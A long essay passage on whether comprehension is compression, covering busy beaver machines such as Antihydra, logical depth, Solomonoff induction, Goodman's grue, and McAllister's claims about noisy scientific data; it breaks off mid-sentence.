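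Nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts, although there is a convincing argument that it doesn't. The score rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number, and the machine halts if the score reaches −1. Suppose that odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails. Let r be the chance that the score ever falls one point below where it is now. Either the next number is odd, and the score falls at once, or the next number is even, and the score has to fall by three points later. So

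r = ½ + ½r³.

The relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. From a score of n, the chance of ever reaching −1 is rⁿ⁺¹. According to BusyBeaverWiki, people have applied the rule 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times, and the score by then was above 137 billion. The chance of halting from there is less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

The mathematician John Conway called claims like this "probviously" true. But the numbers are not random, because the starting value of 8 determines every one of them, and a proof would have to show that they do not favor odd numbers in the long run. The answer may depend on how the powers of 3/2 behave, the subject of an old open question called Mahler's Z-number problem. The problem also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if we keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and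 adding one when it is odd. The science journalist Brubaker warns against treating them as the same problem in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. A proof of the Collatz conjecture would not automatically settle Antihydra, although its methods might help.

### The busy beaver proofs

Researchers found Antihydra while playing the busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The busy beaver number S(n) is the most steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, and no program can decide that for all machines.

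To establish S(n) for a particular n, researchers have to determine whether every n-state machine halts, so the game is close to a census of very short programs. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof goes through 181,385,789 machines. General methods settled all but 13, and the researchers wrote a separate proof for each of those. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

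With six states there are about 33 billion machines to consider. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 of them as undecided, or about one in 25 million. The number falls to 608 if equivalent machines count once. These include more than a dozen "cryptids" like Antihydra, and researchers believe that deciding whether a cryptid halts is a hard mathematical problem. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They present this as a hopeful tradition, since Allen Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990 and turned out to be wrong.

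There is a proven limit to what standard mathematics can show about some longer programs. One Turing machine with 748 states, whose description would fit on a few pages, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

The census also includes programs that people can understand. Brubaker points out that the most notable five- and six-state machines found so far have fairly simple high-level descriptions, though some researchers had expected the longest-running ones to be "spaghetti code" with no such description. The five-state champion, for example, takes 47 million steps to carry out a procedure that the mathematician Pascal Michel identified in 1993. The procedure starts with x = 0 and divides x by 3. If the remainder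 is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3; if it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3; and the procedure repeats with the new x. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts. The values begin 0, 6, 16, 34, and the 15th, 12,284, is the first with a remainder of 2.

Nobody designed these machines to be readable, so they are evidence that a short program can have a simple description that its author did not intend. But researchers may call a machine notable partly because they have found a rule for it. BusyBeaverWiki also lists several chaotic machines that nobody has connected to any familiar mathematical problem.

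An AI system has recently added more examples. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a program, based on Google's Gemini language model, that simulates undecided machines, compresses the results into equations, and proves in Lean, another proof assistant, that the equations match the machines. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system found rules for 11 machines that nobody had previously documented, but nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 halts. The system looks mainly for rules like Antihydra's, so we can't infer from its success how many of the other machines have readable rules of a different kind.

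The small proportion of undecided machines is also weak evidence about predictors, because many of the easily settled machines soon fall into a simple repeating pattern. A program that does so little could not predict anything interesting.

### Whether comprehension is compression

Antihydra is a problem for Chaitin's thesis that comprehension is compression. Its table is 56 bits long, while the four lines of Python that state its arithmetic rule take several hundred. Lengths in different languages are only roughly comparable, but the rule clearly doesn't compress the table much. Yet people who have the rule understand the machine far better than those who have only the table. They know what the machine is counting, why it would halt and which famous problems it resembles.

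Formal proofs are an even harder case for Chaitin's thesis. A short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, and print the first that proves a given statement. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually print one, so that proof has a low Kolmogorov complexity even if it is a billion lines long. Someone who has the search program has learned nothing about why the statement is true, but on Chaitin's thesis they would comprehend the proof.

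Geek News Central's *The Unreadable Proof #1888* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its language model, Claude, and announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the only part that Alpöge published for people to read is a four-page note. Claude also wrote a version in ordinary prose, which runs to more than 250,000 pages. If the proof is correct, every step follows from earlier ones and software can check them all, but nobody could read the whole chain. So people can understand a world-model made of simple steps only if the number of steps they have to follow to answer a particular question is also manageable.

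Within days, Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. At 40 lines a page, that is about 1,900 pages, which a team of mathematicians could read. Shortening the proof brought people much closer to understanding it, but they could still check every page and not see why the hypothesis is true.

These cases are still consistent with a weaker thesis, that people need compression to comprehend large bodies of data, because they can't keep them in their heads, but that compression alone is not enough. It is not enough partly because, as Chaitin himself acknowledged, simple laws may be slow to yield predictions. He knew that Wolfram was more interested in systems that nobody can predict faster than by running them, but he left running time out of his measure because he thought including it would destroy an elegant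 theory. His measure therefore cannot distinguish a law that people can use from a search that would outlast the universe.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth uses compression to argue that deep knowledge will be opaque. He points out that a fully compressed object looks like noise. If a much shorter program could print the shortest program for some data, a computer could run the shorter program, then run its output, and so produce the data from fewer bits than the supposed minimum. The shortest program therefore has no pattern left that would let anyone shorten it much. Wyeth infers that if understanding is compression, acquiring deep knowledge means filling a brain with "executable noise", which looks like white noise from the outside but which the right machine can run.

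Wyeth is right that the shortest program would look like noise, but that doesn't mean the knowledge in it is unreadable. A compressed copy of Wikipedia also looks like noise, and it decompresses into readable articles. Similarly, the shortest program could build readable structures as it runs. Wyeth's argument only means that we shouldn't expect to understand the program by reading its code.

This is a problem for Ruthenis's plan because ordinary Python is full of repetition that can be compressed, such as keywords, spaces and variable names. People who compete to write the shortest code sometimes compress a program into a dense string of characters and add a short command that unpacks and runs it. In a program of millions of lines, the command would add almost nothing to the length, while the compression would reduce it a great deal. The shortest description in Python would therefore probably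 be a few legible lines followed by a huge block of unreadable characters.

The practical adjustments Ruthenis has in mind could probably deal with packed code, since the program includes the unpacking command and anyone can run it. The program that prints primes is more worrying because Wilson's theorem was never in its code, so no command can recover it.

### Whether to penalize slow programs

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of complexity that includes running time. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, among programs of nearly the shortest possible length. In a common form of the definition,

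depth of x = the smallest running time of any p such that U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s,

where s is a small allowance in bits. Without the allowance, an object could count as deep merely because its shortest program is one bit shorter than another program that runs a million times faster.

By Bennett's measure, an object is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to produce from any description of about that length. A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program contains the tosses and only has to copy them out. The first proof that a search through all proofs would find is probably deep, since any program that printed it quickly would have to store much of it. The measure therefore separates objects that took a lot of work to make from those that are random.

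But depth is a poor guide to whether people can understand something. The unpredictable output of the cipher world is shallow, because its code and key are short and the code runs quickly. A table of the exact positions of many stars that attract one another can take a long time to compute, even though students learn the law behind it at school.

The same problem limits what a penalty on slow programs can do. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to a program's length:

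Kt(x) = the smallest |p| + log₂ t such that p outputs x in t steps.

Each doubling of the running time then adds one bit to a program's total. A search for a proof that takes 2 to the power of a million steps adds a million bits, so a program that stores a proof shorter than that will beat it. This removes the most absurd cases from Chaitin's theory, because programs that nobody could run no longer count as good explanations.

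Adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length makes almost no difference to the cipher. Suppose the generator takes a thousand steps for each bit of output and produces a billion bits. Its running time is 10¹² steps, which adds about 40 bits. Any program that prints a billion bits needs at least a billion steps, which adds about 30 bits. The cipher's time penalty is therefore only about 10 bits above the minimum, while its description is nearly a billion bits shorter than its output.

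A heavier penalty on running time could even make programs harder to read, because it favors fast programs whether or not people can understand them. The method students learn for multiplying matrices is short and clear, but the faster methods are much harder to follow. The large networks that let AlphaZero play quickly are another example.

### From Python to a better language

Ruthenis's argument about languages is meant to show that the search will produce something readable even if nobody defines readability. Its first premise is that people can already read the language we use to measure a program's length, such as Python. The premise is true of individual instructions and many programs.

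The argument also correctly assumes that the compressor must use bits to define any better language, however alien. *Research Agenda* adds that translating between any two general-purpose languages takes a fixed number of extra bits, because one interpreter works for every program. But if a program in the alien language is baffling, the Python program made by attaching an interpreter to it is baffling too.

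Ruthenis then rules out a neural network as the shortest definition because it has so many parameters. However, a compressor can use a neural network without storing its parameters. It starts with an untrained network, uses it to predict the next piece of the data, and records only the information needed to correct the prediction. It then trains the network on that piece and moves on to the next. To recover the data, a computer repeats the same training, using the recorded corrections. Fabrice Bellard's compression program NNCP works this way.

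The complete description consists of a short training program and a list of corrections. A search for short descriptions could therefore return a clear training program whose learned model is as hard to understand as any other network. Ruthenis can reply that this wastes bits, because the network makes many mistakes early in training, and stating the right concepts at the start would avoid them. But stating the concepts saves bits only if it takes fewer bits than correcting the mistakes, which depends on what the world is like.

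Ruthenis gives a second argument for the same conclusion. If people could eventually discover the better language themselves after some decades of work, a chain of abstractions would lead from their current concepts to the new ones, and each link would be simple enough for a person to find. He infers that the compressor would define the language through the simplest such chain.

This shows that a readable chain would exist, but not that it would be the shortest definition. People need each link to find the next one or to be convinced that it is right. A compressor can leave out any link that doesn't affect the output, just as the program that prints primes leaves out Wilson's theorem. The thought experiment also assumes that people can understand the better language, which is a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

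The commenter replying to Ruthenis found it hard to imagine a language in which all compressible things are readable. If reading a program means knowing what it will do, we can prove that no such language exists. Suppose a general-purpose language had a fixed method of reading that always revealed whether a program halts. A computer could then decide whether any Turing machine halts by translating it into that language and applying the method, but no procedure can decide this for every machine.

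The objection is less decisive if readability only requires each step to be simple. Any Python program consists of simple instructions, so a reader can always follow it one instruction at a time. But this may not help much, since readers of Antihydra have followed every step from its table to the arithmetic and still can't say whether it halts. A world-model made of such parts would be readable in Ruthenis's sense, but people might not be able to use it to answer their questions.

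The argument depends on the premise that our universe is well-abstracting. Ruthenis relies on this openly, saying that a black box can't be the shortest definition if the universe has the "abstraction-friendly" structure he expects. In the cipher world, Python is just as readable, the definition of a new language is just as long, and a shortest description exists, yet nobody could learn that world a little at a time. The rest of the argument applies equally to both worlds, so only a fact about our world can make its conclusion true here.

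A compressor will keep a concept only if stating it once saves more bits than the statement takes up. The concept of temperature would probably survive, because a description of the world could use it in millions of places. An explanation that people need only once, to see why one piece of code works, would save no bits, so the shortest description would leave it out.

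## What "encountered" assumes about induction

Every general-purpose language contains short programs that nobody can follow, so Ruthenis can only hope that people will rarely encounter them. That hope is partly a prediction about future observations, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what could justify such predictions. It is also ambiguous, because "encounter" can mean at least three things.

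### Three meanings of "encounter"

Encrypted data illustrate the differences. Most internet traffic today is encrypted. As in the cipher world, each message comes from a short program and a secret key, and an eavesdropper can't gradually learn to predict it.

People might encounter a program in the sense that nature runs it and its output is among the data of our world. In this sense, everyone with a phone encounters unlearnable programs all day, because phones send and receive encrypted messages. Whether such programs are rare depends on how we weight the data. Encrypted messages account for most of the bits in the internet's cables but almost none of the collisions between molecules in the air, so a defender of the hope could call them a tiny part of what happens on Earth only after choosing a weighting. A claim about data that nobody has collected also needs a weighting over the possible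 worlds the data might come from.

People might instead encounter a program because a search for good predictors finds it. A search will practically never find a cipher's key, so it will store the messages as noise. In this sense the example doesn't refute the hope, but only because the search has failed. Searches do find other programs that are hard to read, such as the shortened rule for leap years. Which programs a search finds depends on which ones it tries first or ranks higher. This amounts to a weighting over programs, of which the universal prior is one example.

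Finally, an agent might encounter a program in the sense that it keeps the program because it works. This sense weights predictions by how much each one matters to the agent. People need to predict traffic, the weather and one another, but someone reading the news on a phone doesn't need to predict the encrypted bits, because the phone has the key. The hope is most plausible in this sense, because an agent can ignore many of the things it can't predict. But it can't ignore competitors and enemies, who have good reasons to be unpredictable.

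Ruthenis relies on all three meanings. His premise that the universe is well-abstracting is about the programs nature runs. His plan is to search for a program. Because the result must reproduce the data without loss, every bit counts equally, whether or not anyone cares about it. His main evidence, that people understand the world through layers of concepts, comes from programs that agents have kept. People may have readable concepts for the parts of the world they needed to predict and none for the rest.

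### Why some worlds must count for more

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, imply that if all possible worlds count equally, no method of prediction is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time whether it will be tasty.

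If we write 1 for tasty and 0 for not, there are eight possible worlds, from 000 to 111. A predictor has to make a guess for each of the seven records it might have when it guesses: the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits. So there are 2⁷, or 128, possible predictors. One of them guesses 0 on the first morning and then repeats the previous bit. Another guesses 0 on the first morning and then always expects the opposite of the previous bit. Their mistakes are as follows:

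| World | Mistakes when repeating the last bit | Mistakes when reversing the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 predictors is perfect in one world, makes one mistake in three worlds, makes two in another three, and is always wrong in the remaining one. Whatever the bits so far, the next bit is 0 in half of the worlds that fit them and 1 in the other half. If all eight worlds are equally likely, no guess is better than another, and every predictor is wrong half the time on average.

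The tie disappears if regular worlds are more probable. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of ¼, and the other six worlds share the remaining half equally. The predictor that repeats the last bit makes about 1.17 mistakes on average, and the one that reverses it makes about 1.83.

Wolpert's own theorems concern classification, in which a program learns from labeled examples and then labels new ones. He counts only mistakes on cases outside the training examples. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), his look back at the theorems, explains that counting a program's ability to reproduce its training examples could be misleading.

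Giving every world the same weight is a strong assumption, though it may look neutral. It is the same as assuming that fair coin tosses produce the data, in which case nobody can learn anything from the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who worked out that anyone who weights all infinite binary sequences equally is certain, before seeing any data, that no program can generate the sequence and that ones will make up half of it in the long run.

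Wolpert answered that his critics have to justify their own weighting. He also averaged over the possible weightings, and found that as many of them favor one algorithm as favor another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this raises the same problem again, because averaging over weightings assumes that they all count equally, and Wolpert has to defend that assumption as much as anyone else. They also say it isn't clear that a probability distribution over possible worlds means anything. They accept a weaker result: for every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Legg's opposite-bit sequences are an example.

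Even the weaker result creates a problem for Ruthenis. Nobody can show by logic alone that a search for compact predictors will succeed, so the hope that it will depends on a premise that favors regular worlds.

### Uniformity and law

The oldest candidate for what induction assumes is that nature is uniform, so that what people have not observed resembles what they have. David Hume argued in the 18th century that no one can establish this. Logic can't prove it, because nature could change course tomorrow without contradiction, and experience can't, because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. The same circularity threatens any attempt to use how well natural data have compressed so far as evidence that short programs will keep predicting our world. Hume also noticed that animals expect like events to follow like causes. He remarked that any argument for this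 must be too difficult for an animal to have found, in a passage quoted in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025). So an agent can rely on induction successfully without any justification for it.

Some philosophers deny that induction needs a general premise about nature. On their local view, each inference rests on assumptions about its own subject. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this view to machine learning, where many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user considers worth trying. Theorists can prove that an algorithm does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the model without proving that the model is any good. This is a reasonable defense of ordinary statistics, but it helps Ruthenis less, because he wants one search to compress a large and varied body of data, and nobody will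 supply a separate model for each subject.

Uniformity is also too vague, because every world is uniform in some respect. Defining it as obedience to laws doesn't solve this, because, as Leibniz warned, a complicated enough rule can fit anything. In his example, a geometer can always find a curve that passes through points scattered at random over a sheet of paper. For 100 points at different horizontal positions, a polynomial with 100 coefficients is enough, but its equation is about as long as the list of points.

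Chaitin quotes 1932 lectures in which the mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded that saying strict laws govern nature is empty unless those laws are mathematically simple. Weyl was astonished that physicists found simpler relations as they broke phenomena into finer parts, when one would expect more complicated ones. Yet he thought this weakened determinism, because it made the meaning of "law" depend on the "fluctuating distinction" between simple and complicated functions.

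### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much this distinction depends on language. He called an object "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald people have observed is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one they observe will be blue.

Goodman argued that "green" seems simple and "grue" seems compound only because of the words we grew up with. He imagined people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" instead, where bleen things are blue if observed and green if not. For these people "green" is the compound, because it means grue if observed and bleen if not. The two languages are symmetrical, so there is no logical reason to prefer ours.

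*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* restates the puzzle in terms of programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. In another general-purpose language, a single command might print ten zeros and then ones forever, while printing only zeros might take several lines. A universal prior based on that language could predict a 1 after ten zeros. Its predictions would eventually improve with more data, but this could take arbitrarily long because there is no limit on how badly the language can suit the data.

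Wei Dai asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether complexity is subjective. A commenter on the post suggests that every language has some bias. Turing machines favor worlds like cellular automata, English favors explanations in terms of minds, and some other language might favor continuous mathematics.

Ruthenis is better placed than most, because he picks Python for its readability, before seeing what compresses well. But he then also has to defend the premise that our world has a short description in Python or in a language that is easy to build from it. Physicists need only the weaker assumption that they can find some language in which the laws are short.

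### Solomonoff's error bound

Lang tries to answer the skeptics with what he considers a minimal assumption, that our world is computed. Weighting all histories equally makes prediction impossible, so he weights the bits of programs equally instead. This leads to a form of Solomonoff's method, which has a striking guarantee.

Suppose the shortest program for an infinite sequence is 1,000 bits long. The universal prior includes that program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it gives any initial part of the sequence at least that probability. The probability of an initial part is the product of the probabilities the prior gives to each of its bits in turn. Each time the prior gives the correct bit a probability of 50% or less, the product shrinks by at least half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times in the whole sequence.

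Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* turns the same reasoning into a limit on squared errors. If the prior gives the correct bit a probability of a, the squared error is (1 − a)², which is never more than −½ ln a. Adding up over all the bits gives

total squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K,

where K is the length of the shortest program. For 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. A predictor that always gives 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on each bit, so it would pass that total in fewer than 1,400 bits and continue to add errors forever.

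The bound also covers sources whose data are partly random. The error on each bit is then the difference between the prior's probability and the true one, K is the complexity of the rule that sets the true probabilities, and the bound applies to the expected total error. The formula may also need a constant that depends on the programming language.

The guarantee doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the source. If the code and key of the cipher world take up 20,000 bits, then in a stream of a billion bits the universal prior will assign the correct bit a probability of 50% or less no more than 20,000 times. No practical method could do this, because the prior in effect tries all the keys at once. So even someone who accepts Solomonoff's method completely has no reason yet to expect a modular or readable world.

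### Whether the bound justifies Occam's razor

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg argues that the bound depends on an assumption about which sequences people will encounter. The method is reliable for every sequence that a program can generate, and for computable sources of chance, but it can fail on others. Calling it universal assumes that our world never produces those others. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate whether all physical processes are computable. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

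We can avoid the assumption by claiming less, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach did. He conceded that induction might fail, and hoped to show that it would succeed if any method could. A combination of all computable predictors nearly does this, since its total loss is never much more than that of any one of them. But the combination isn't itself computable. If only computable methods count as possible, it isn't one of them, and if uncomputable methods count too, some of them can do much better than it does.

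Sterkenburg's second argument is that the preference for short programs plays no part in the predictor's success. The bound depends on every possible source having some weight, a property called dominance. Suppose we move half of the universal prior's weight to a single absurd program a million bits long. Every other source keeps half of its former weight, so the limit on the total squared error in predicting it rises by only about 0.35. The new prior gives one very long program far more weight than any short one, but it still learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg also proved that the same family of priors can be defined without mentioning program length.

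A prior that favors short programs, as Occam's razor recommends, makes fewer errors when the source is simple. That is a good reason to use one if the world is likely to be simple, but it can't also be the reason for thinking that the world is simple.

Practical learners raise a further problem, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method for some choice of programming language, and any predictor favors data that are simple by some measure. Sterkenburg therefore thinks it's more useful to ask what bias a method has and which data suit it. He discusses work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who chose the settings of neural networks at random and found that functions a standard compression algorithm could shorten came up far more often. This is some evidence of how neural networks weight functions in a search, but Sterkenburg denies that it connects the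 networks to a universal standard of simplicity.

### Joe Carlsmith's doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the universal prior promising but far from proven. He begins by arguing for some preference for short programs. There are infinitely many programs, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 can have a probability of one in a thousand or more, at most a million can have one in a million or more, and so on. Beyond some length, all programs must be very improbable. But as Carlsmith recognizes, this doesn't require favoring shorter programs within any finite range of lengths. Someone could consider longer programs more likely up to a trillion bits and favor shorter ones only after that.

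Carlsmith is also unimpressed by the defense that any two programming languages give results that differ only by a finite amount. A finite difference can still be too large, just as a student can't excuse an unfinished assignment by saying she would have finished it in some finite time. The defense works only if people have enough data to make up for a badly chosen language. Carlsmith doesn't know how to estimate how much they would need, but he suspects that for an arbitrary language it would be more than anyone observes in a lifetime.

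In practice, people choose languages that seem natural to them, such as Python. If they choose Python because the known laws of physics are short in it, they have used evidence about the world to select a prior that was supposed to come before all evidence. Others could hold that some languages are objectively simpler than others. Carlsmith calls this view simplicity realism, and worries that people who hold it mistake a fact about human brains for a fact about all possible worlds.

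His last doubt matters especially for a world-model that people are supposed to read. Solomonoff's method finds programs that print the right observations, but those programs may not describe the world as it is. The shortest program might simulate a simple cellular automaton for an immense time, until something inside it simulates our physics, and then output what an observer in that simulation sees. It would predict perfectly but could badly mislead a person who read it as an account of the world.

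### Maxwell's graded theses

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argues that physicists already assume that the universe is comprehensible, and should admit it. Every accepted theory has endless rivals that fit the same observations. For example, one rival to Newton's law of gravitation agrees with it except for two gold spheres of a thousand tons each, which attract each other according to a different formula. Nobody has tested this, but no physicist takes the rival seriously. Maxwell concludes that physics rests on a permanent assumption that the universe is not a patchwork of different laws for special cases.

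In *The Comprehensibility of the Universe* (1998), he proposes dividing the assumption into theses that range from weak to strong. The weakest is that people can gain some knowledge of their surroundings. They lose nothing by accepting it, because no inquiry can succeed if it is false. A stronger thesis is that the universe is comprehensible in some way, and a stronger one still is that a single pattern of physical law runs through everything. The strongest is physicists' current belief about the form of that pattern, for example that the world consists of particles or of fields. When a research program fails, scientists should revise the strongest theses first.

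Maxwell also grades how unified a theory is. A theory gets the highest grade if its laws have the same content for all the phenomena it covers, and a lower grade if the content differs between sets of phenomena. He thinks this avoids the problem of grue, because the grade depends on what a theory claims about the world, which doesn't change with the vocabulary. This reply is not conclusive, because someone who thinks in terms of grue would say that an emerald that stays green when observed has changed. We need a prior judgment about which things are alike to decide whether two laws have the same content.

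The series is useful for organizing the claims inside Ruthenis's hope because it separates the assumptions that science can't do without from the riskier ones. Compressibility would be close to the thesis of a single pattern of law. Readability would be a stronger thesis, because a unified law can still be impossible to follow. Antihydra, for example, obeys the same 12-entry table at every step. Maxwell's argument that science has to presuppose comprehensibility doesn't support this stronger thesis, because scientists have managed without knowing whether every pattern in nature is readable.

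### The statistical argument

Another defense of simple rules requires no claim about the universe as a whole. Suppose someone tests a single rule on 10,000 cases, drawn independently from one source, and it is wrong in 5% of them. It will almost certainly be wrong in about 5% of future cases from the same source. But if the person tries an enormous number of rules and keeps the best, that one may have done well by luck. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so a short rule that does well is less likely to have done so by luck.

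To make this precise, we fix a code for rules before seeing any data, in which no rule's code is the beginning of another's. Let L be the length of a rule's code in bits and m the number of cases. With a probability of at least 99%, every rule satisfies

future error rate ≤ observed error rate + √((L ln 2 + ln 100) / 2m).

With 10,000 cases, the added term is about 6 percentage points for a rule of 100 bits, so a rule that was wrong on 5% of those cases will be wrong on at most about 11% of new ones. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the added term is 59 points, which makes the guarantee useless. With a million cases, the added term for the 10,000-bit rule falls to about 6 points.

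This argument fits the third meaning of "encounter", a rule that an agent keeps because it works. The rule doesn't have to be true, and the agent doesn't need a theory of everything. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) finds a qualified justification in statistical learning theory for keeping models simple. He recognizes that the theory's guarantees are relative to a chosen model, which makes it hard to defend simplicity without assuming the conclusion. In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) responds with a means-ends argument, which recommends giving up some fit for simplicity to reach the learner's goal.

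But the assumption of independent draws from one source is strong. It rules out grue because it implies that unseen emeralds come from the same source as observed ones. The assumption is reasonable for cards from a shuffled deck but poor for economies or climates, where each observation depends on earlier ones and the source itself changes.

We can also use any code, provided that we choose it in advance, so the guarantee is the same for English as for a language with a short word for "grue". The guarantee does not mean that any short rule will be accurate. If coin tosses produce the labels, every short rule will be wrong about half the time and will continue to be wrong that often.

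Long rules can also work well. Neural networks often predict new cases accurately, although the classical theory gives no reason to expect this. An agent that keeps whatever works may therefore end up with predictors that are neither short nor readable.

### Premises that no version avoids

Every version of the hope assumes that the patterns people have found will continue where they have not looked. Maxwell's version assumes that physical law is unified, Solomonoff's method assumes a program that doesn't change while it runs, and the statistical argument assumes a single source. Hume's objection applies to all of them. So does Goodman's, because we need some standard of what counts as the same pattern before we can say that a pattern has continued.

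Everyone who boards an airplane relies on these two premises, so they are not a special weakness of Ruthenis's plan. But he also needs his standard to suit both human readers and the world. The best reason to expect that it will is that human brains evolved in this world. Lang similarly suggests that when data are scarce, people may do better to trust the expectations evolution gave them than Solomonoff's prior. But evolution would have adapted those expectations to food, weather and other people, and a world-model that yields new science has to cover much more.

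The remaining premise, which is specific to the hope, is that a search among the compact programs that predict our world well will mostly find ones whose parts people can learn separately and understand. No general defense of induction supports this premise, because ciphers and readable laws can both be short, and both continue their patterns. Support has to come from particular facts about our world, or from an argument that observers could exist only in a world where the premise holds.

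## Whether natural data are compressible, and why

Compressibility seems the easiest to support of the four claims in Ruthenis's hope, since any laptop can compress ordinary files. But the philosopher James McAllister argued in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003) that sets of scientific observations and measurements are incompressible, because each data point depends partly on perturbations that follow no pattern. By perturbations he meant such things as friction, vibration, dirt and the habits of the person reading the instrument.

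### What a law saves on noisy measurements

*Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019) discusses one of McAllister's examples, Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. The formula agreed with the measurements to one part in 40,000. McAllister called this agreement impressive but denied that the formula compressed the data, because it doesn't produce the measured values exactly.

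A description of the data can make up for this by adding a list of corrections to the formula. Suppose a sensor records the position of a clock's pendulum to the nearest millimeter, on a scale with 1,024 marks. Each reading takes 10 bits, so 10,000 readings take 100,000 bits. A formula for the swing, including its width, period and starting point, might take 1,000 bits. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 millimeters, correcting a reading takes on average about

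½ log₂(2πe × 2²) ≈ 3.05 bits.

The formula and the corrections together take about 31,500 bits, which is less than a third of the original record.

Now suppose the sensor reports its readings in steps 1,024 times finer but is no more accurate. Each reading takes 20 bits and each correction about 13, so the record grows to 200,000 bits and the description to about 131,500. The formula still saves nearly 7 bits per reading, but that is now 34% of the record instead of 68%, because the extra digits are pure noise. The percentage by which a law compresses data therefore depends heavily on how much noise people choose to record.

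The same arithmetic is more favorable to McAllister in Balmer's case. Balmer's formula agrees with the measured wavelengths to one part in 40,000, so it gives about 15 bits of each. Writing out the formula takes about 115 bits, including about 15 for its constant. Balmer started with four wavelengths, or about 60 bits, so his formula probably didn't compress the data he had. It would have done so with eight or nine wavelengths, and physicists have since measured many more.

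Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005 by pointing to dozens of papers, on subjects from protein structure to wildfires, that use a method called minimum message length. The method looks for the pattern with the shortest combined length of pattern and corrections. McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, objected that an infinite data set would need an infinite list of corrections, so the method would save nothing. Wheeler answers that the universe may well be finite. But the objection fails even if the universe is infinite, because the pendulum's readings would still take about 3 bits each instead of 10, however long the record became.

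McAllister also claimed that raw data pass statistical tests for randomness. According to Wheeler, he conceded that measurements fail one of these tests, because about 30% of them begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. That imbalance alone saves about 0.3 bits per number. McAllister accepted the view that the imbalance was a side effect of the units scientists use. He also argued that readings of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 look closely related only because of where the scale has its zero, since on another scale they would be −1, 0 and 1. But moving the zero compresses the data. The instruction to add 1,000 appears once in the description, and each reading then takes less than 2 bits instead of 10.

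His conclusion was milder than his thesis, and most of his critics could accept it. He allowed that a law compresses a regularity that scientists pick out of the data, but held that the rest is incompressible noise. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, McAllister (2011) went further and argued that every data set contains every possible pattern, each with some amount of noise, and that the amount doesn't affect how good the evidence for a pattern is. This is hard to accept, because the amount of noise determines whether using a pattern shortens the record at all. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ possible records can be shortened by more than 1,000 bits, yet the pendulum's formula shortens its record by 68,500 bits.

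### Short laws and long initial conditions

Some data would resist compression even if every instrument were perfect. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, illustrate this with a very simple law. Start with a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, so

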